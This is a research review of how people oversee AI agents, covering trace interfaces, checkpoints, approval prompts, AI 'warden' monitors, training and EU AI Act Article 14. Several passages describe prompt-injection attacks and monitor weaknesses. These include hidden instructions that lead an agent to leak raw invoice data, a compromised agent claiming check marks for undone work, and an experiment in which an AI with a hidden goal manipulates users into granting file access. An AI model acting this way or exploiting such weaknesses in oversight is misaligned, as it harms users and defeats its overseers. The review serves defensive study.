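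The effect of attacks being rare probably carries over to agents, because it depends on how often people encounter attacks and on the consequences of a false alarm, not on whether the software advises or acts. The effect may well be stronger for users of agents, who encounter attacks less often than anyone in these experiments did. People who can do the task unaided should have an advantage with agents too, though the evidence for this is less direct. It fits the cadets' results and the finding that developers could not judge an agent's work in an unfamiliar programming language.

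The rates at which people switched their answers apply much more narrowly. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments formed a view before they saw the advice. Someone who delegates a task to an agent usually hasn't formed a view when the agent returns its work, and may never form one. Committing to an answer first probably makes people less likely to change it, so these experiments may understate how readily users accept an agent's finished work.

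In the aircraft task, a person who ignored the advice kept their own answer, so bad advice could do harm only if they acted on it. A user who ignores an agent, however, lets its actions stand. The aircraft experiments could not measure this kind of failure, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants never had to catch something the aid had left out. Of these experiments, the one with the code generator comes closest to testing an agent, since its users started from code that was already written and had to intervene to make it safe. Depending on the flaw, 70% to 90% of them left the attacker's version in place.

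## What helps users notice

The developers who left an attacker's code in place could see all of it on their screens, but they would have needed time and some knowledge of security to find the flaw. By the earlier cost-benefit rule, designers can help users by making checks easier, by making checks more likely to find a fault, or by asking for checks when a fault is likely or would be serious. These aims can conflict, because an interface that makes checking feel easy may save time without helping people find more faults.

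### Making an agent's work cheaper to check

An agent could explain its work, but in earlier experiments with AI advice, explanations did not make people rely less on wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they gain from it. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. The paper concludes that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, which fits the view that users stop checking when the effort seems greater than the benefit.

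Most agents record their work in a trace of planned steps, actions, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors in these traces. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

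The second study tried shorter summaries, including a flowchart of the agent's steps and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details where mistakes occur.

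In the last study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
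| Average confidence when they missed one, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the table follow from the overall accuracy the paper reports, 72.9% and 77.1%, and from its other averages. The counts show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct answers, and that they caught no more of the wrong ones. People seemed to catch wrong answers faster, though with so few cases this could be chance, and they felt surer of the wrong answers they missed.

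The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers added these by hand to every requirement listed as met in the agent's own trace, so a compromised agent could get check marks for work it had not done. The new interface might do better in daily use, because participants in the study could browse freely and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do at work.

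### Choosing when to check

A user who checks only the final result may discover a mistake long after the agent made it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people work with existing agents. The participants typically checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to diagnose any mistake, corrected the agent, and waited while it redid the work. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

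The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the time this sequence takes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a mistake spoils everything after it. A ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 4.1 steps on average. If they also check after step five, it redoes about 1.3 steps in each half, or 2.6 in all. (These figures ignore new mistakes in the redone steps.) The extra check saves time if it takes the user less time than the agent needs for about one and a half steps.

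The full model allows steps to differ in reliability and cost. If *i* is the last step the user has confirmed and *j* is the next checkpoint, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Pₘ* × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time needed to confirm the result at step *j*. *P*₀ is the chance that every step since *i* is right, in which case the user continues from *j*. *Pₘ* is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*, and the sum covers every step after *i* up to *j*. For each possible mistake, the user spends time *D* finding it and *F* explaining how to fix it, then waits time *R* while the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step onward. Because the last step always has a checkpoint, a computer can start there and work backwards, choosing the best next checkpoint for each earlier step.

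Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

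This is good evidence that well-timed checks save time, but much weaker evidence that people catch more mistakes. The model assumes that a user who checks will recognise a mistake, yet participants in the earlier study failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 trials. In the larger study, 83% agreed that the checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but this was their opinion, not a measure of detection.

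The model's assumptions also fit ordinary mistakes better than attacks. When the mail agent hides a deadline, its later steps can all be correct, so the user gets no second chance to notice. The researchers suggest updating each step's estimated reliability with a Beta distribution, much like the formula for learned trust. A long clean record would then lead to fewer checkpoints, which would help an attacker who waits. The mandatory checkpoints they propose before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, would protect users better.

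### Making people think before they accept

A user can stop at every checkpoint and still approve without thinking. Cognitive forcing functions are design features that slow people down so that they reason for themselves. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. With AI advice, the user may have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that any disagreement is obvious.

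*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to trust and like the more effective designs less, finding them frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove them. The benefits also went disproportionately to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so those who most need a push to think may gain the least.

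Bad advice still misled some participants in the aircraft experiments after they had given their own answers. Deciding first is also hard to apply to agents, because users would have to do the delegated task themselves to form a complete answer. A smaller commitment might work. For example, a manager could read and rank five of 50 résumés before seeing the agent's shortlist, which would give them something to compare with a biased ranking. This could help against spoiled results, but less against piggyback attacks, because a user can decide which flight to book without considering whether the agent will also buy a membership.

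### Stating what an approval would do

Approval prompts usually describe only the next action, even when the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice data.

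The researchers designed a prompt that shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the consequence, in this case that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice rows. It doesn't indicate whether this breaks the restriction. The user can open the events behind the stated consequence. A separate monitor records these from what the tools did, not from the agent's own account, which avoids the problem with the check marks in the previous interface.

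They tested this prompt on people. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (*d'*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 |
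| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 |

The last column shows sensitivity for each design, calculated by applying the earlier formula to the combined decisions. A refused unsafe request counts as a hit and a refused legitimate one as a false alarm. Sensitivity rises down the table, so people got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, as well as refusing more often.

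Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence helped further, but after statistical adjustment, there were 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The true benefit could therefore be large or absent, and the study, with 20 people per design and no preregistered analysis, is too limited to show which.

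The consequence statement's drawbacks are clearer. People took about twice as long with it as with the short description, and they refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people might read less carefully at work, where far fewer are. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the statement also seemed no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Every statement in the experiment was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong one could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and they recommend testing this next.

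### A second AI that warns the user

All these measures rely on the user to spot the problem. A second AI could watch for it and warn the user. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a language model that reads the user's conversation with an AI and sends the user private notes when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block anything, so the user still decides how to respond.

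In this preregistered experiment, 120 people made four decisions with the help of an AI: whom to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which business plan to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to all the user's files. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden ran on an older, weaker model than the AI it monitored. The drop was largest for investment (45 percentage points) and smallest for hiring (19 points), where it was not statistically significant.

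The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of participants who made the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In hiring, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. When an honest coding agent requested read access to a website folder, the warden flagged the request as too broad, and participants typically offered to share particular files instead. This counted against the warden in the results, but it seems sensible.

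False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use, where most conversations are honest. In simulations with language models in the user's place, the warden issued more than twice as many high-risk notes in manipulated conversations as in honest ones. If the ratio were exactly two to one and 1 conversation in 100 were manipulated, only about 2% of these notes would come from manipulated conversations, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

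A simpler warning might be less annoying but also less useful. In the simulations, the manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could give the reason for a warning than when it could only flag a risk. The simulated users followed advice more closely than people did, so the result needs testing with real users. It is also unclear how much of the benefit in the human experiment came from what was in the notes and how much from people knowing a warden was there.

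The warden read only the conversation, where it could detect an AI that applies pressure or changes its argument. A mail agent that silently omits a deadline does neither. A warden would need to read the agent's log and the mailbox to catch the omission, and then decide which to believe.

*Trusting the Tool* suggests that this could go wrong. The researchers gave language models notes from an analysis program to use when auditing code, and falsified some of the notes. When a note falsely indicated that a safety check was present, one model found 64% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same code. The detection rate of four of seven other models fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely indicated a missing check did much less harm. The models often looked for the check, found it and correctly cleared the code.

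So an AI reviewer may be least careful about the reassuring claims that a compromised agent has most reason to make. Telling the models to treat such claims with caution did not reliably help. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which claims had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when it was given false assurances. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The study covered code audits rather than warnings to users, but it supports letting a warden read the mailbox directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

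Users can also come to trust a warden too much. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and Li and colleagues describe users who took a security warning as a sign of a good system and trusted the system more.

### Training with simulated attacks

Training with simulated attacks could prepare users by letting them experience an attack safely before a real one happens. The earlier experiments give some reason to expect this to work. The Berlin students followed fewer wrong diagnoses if they had already seen the aid make a mistake, and the programmers caught more silent defects after learning their first results.

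However, people may learn to notice only some kinds of failure, like the participants who learned to watch for missed alarms but not for wrong diagnoses. Similarly, a simulated attack that steals data might teach people to look for unexpected emails but not for a biased shortlist. Training would probably need to cover spoiled results, piggyback attacks and actions that appear only in the log.

Asking people after training whether they will be more careful is a poor test of it, because what they say often doesn't match what they do. It also can't show how long any improvement lasts. The Berlin students stayed careful for about two hours, but the programmers' alertness may have faded much sooner, and neither experiment tested people again weeks later. The study of phone permissions comes closest to doing so. Its students first passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, then refused less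 over the next three weeks. But the many harmless warnings they saw may have caused this decline, so it doesn't show how quickly training alone wears off.

A better experiment would randomly assign some users to face a simulated attack, then plant a different attack in their ordinary work several weeks later. It would also count false alarms, since users who learned to suspect everything would catch more attacks but get less use out of the agent.

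### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some companies address automation bias directly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and some that are part of regulated products.

The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The people who oversee a system must be able to remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system.

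Making users aware of automation bias with a notice would probably change little, since the students in the flight simulation followed most of their aid's wrong directives despite a warning. To meet Article 14's other requirements, the system must also show users suitable evidence, because they can't spot an anomaly or interpret an output correctly without it. Article 14 doesn't prescribe an interface, so companies and regulators will have to decide what evidence is enough.

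These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. An agent that ranks résumés would generally fall under Article 14, but one that answers a person's private email generally would not.

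### Better human checks or stricter technical limits

Some researchers doubt that better interfaces can make human checks strong enough, and would rather limit what agents can do. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that organisations designed their meetings, approvals and audits for the speed at which people work, and that agents produce more than these can handle. Agents also tend to write in the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, while a colleague often admits to being unsure. The paper proposes limiting the authority people delegate to agents and keeping evidence about an agent's actions separate from its explanations.

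Hossain and colleagues' results give this position some support. They also used their monitor as a gate that blocked any action that appeared to break the user's restriction or that it could not assess. With the gate, in 120 simulated attacks on each of two agents, unsafe actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The volunteers with the best prompt still approved 24% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of legitimate ones. These results are only roughly comparable because the people and the gate faced different tests. But Anthropic's classifier also stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

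Other monitors do well in their developers' tests. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports that its system reduced the success rate of attacks to 1% or less on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while the agent's performance on its tasks fell by 2%. But each check took 8.2 seconds, so the paper recommends checking only suspicious actions.

The main argument for keeping people involved is that they know what they asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested software that detects injections on 8,400 emails. Some emails made a neutral request, while others added a clause claiming authority the user had not granted. One detector, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wording of an email isn't enough to determine whether its claim is true, because that depends on what the user has authorised.

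A gate can use this knowledge if the user states it in advance. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it could compare actions with the user's restriction, but only 30 when it couldn't. But people can't foresee everything an agent will try, as Yan's participants found when they wrote rules. People's goals also change. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study revised what they wanted after seeing part of the result, and some were happy with an answer that was technically incomplete.

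Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate block clear violations and that people decide the cases it can't assess, with the missing evidence stated in the prompt. Such cases may be common. When the monitor had incomplete records, blocking every uncertain action cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Sending those actions to a person instead could allow many of the blocked tasks to be completed.

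Asking people to decide less often would also give them time for each decision. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence-based prompt. At that rate, five requests a day would take less than three minutes, but 100 would take 55 minutes, and most users would probably start skimming.

However, users may not be good at the decisions left to them. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier had missed. A good gate also makes attacks rarer among the requests that reach users, which makes the remaining attacks easier to miss. Users may therefore help more by deciding whether they want an action, such as a payment or a deletion, than by trying to tell whether an attacker caused it.
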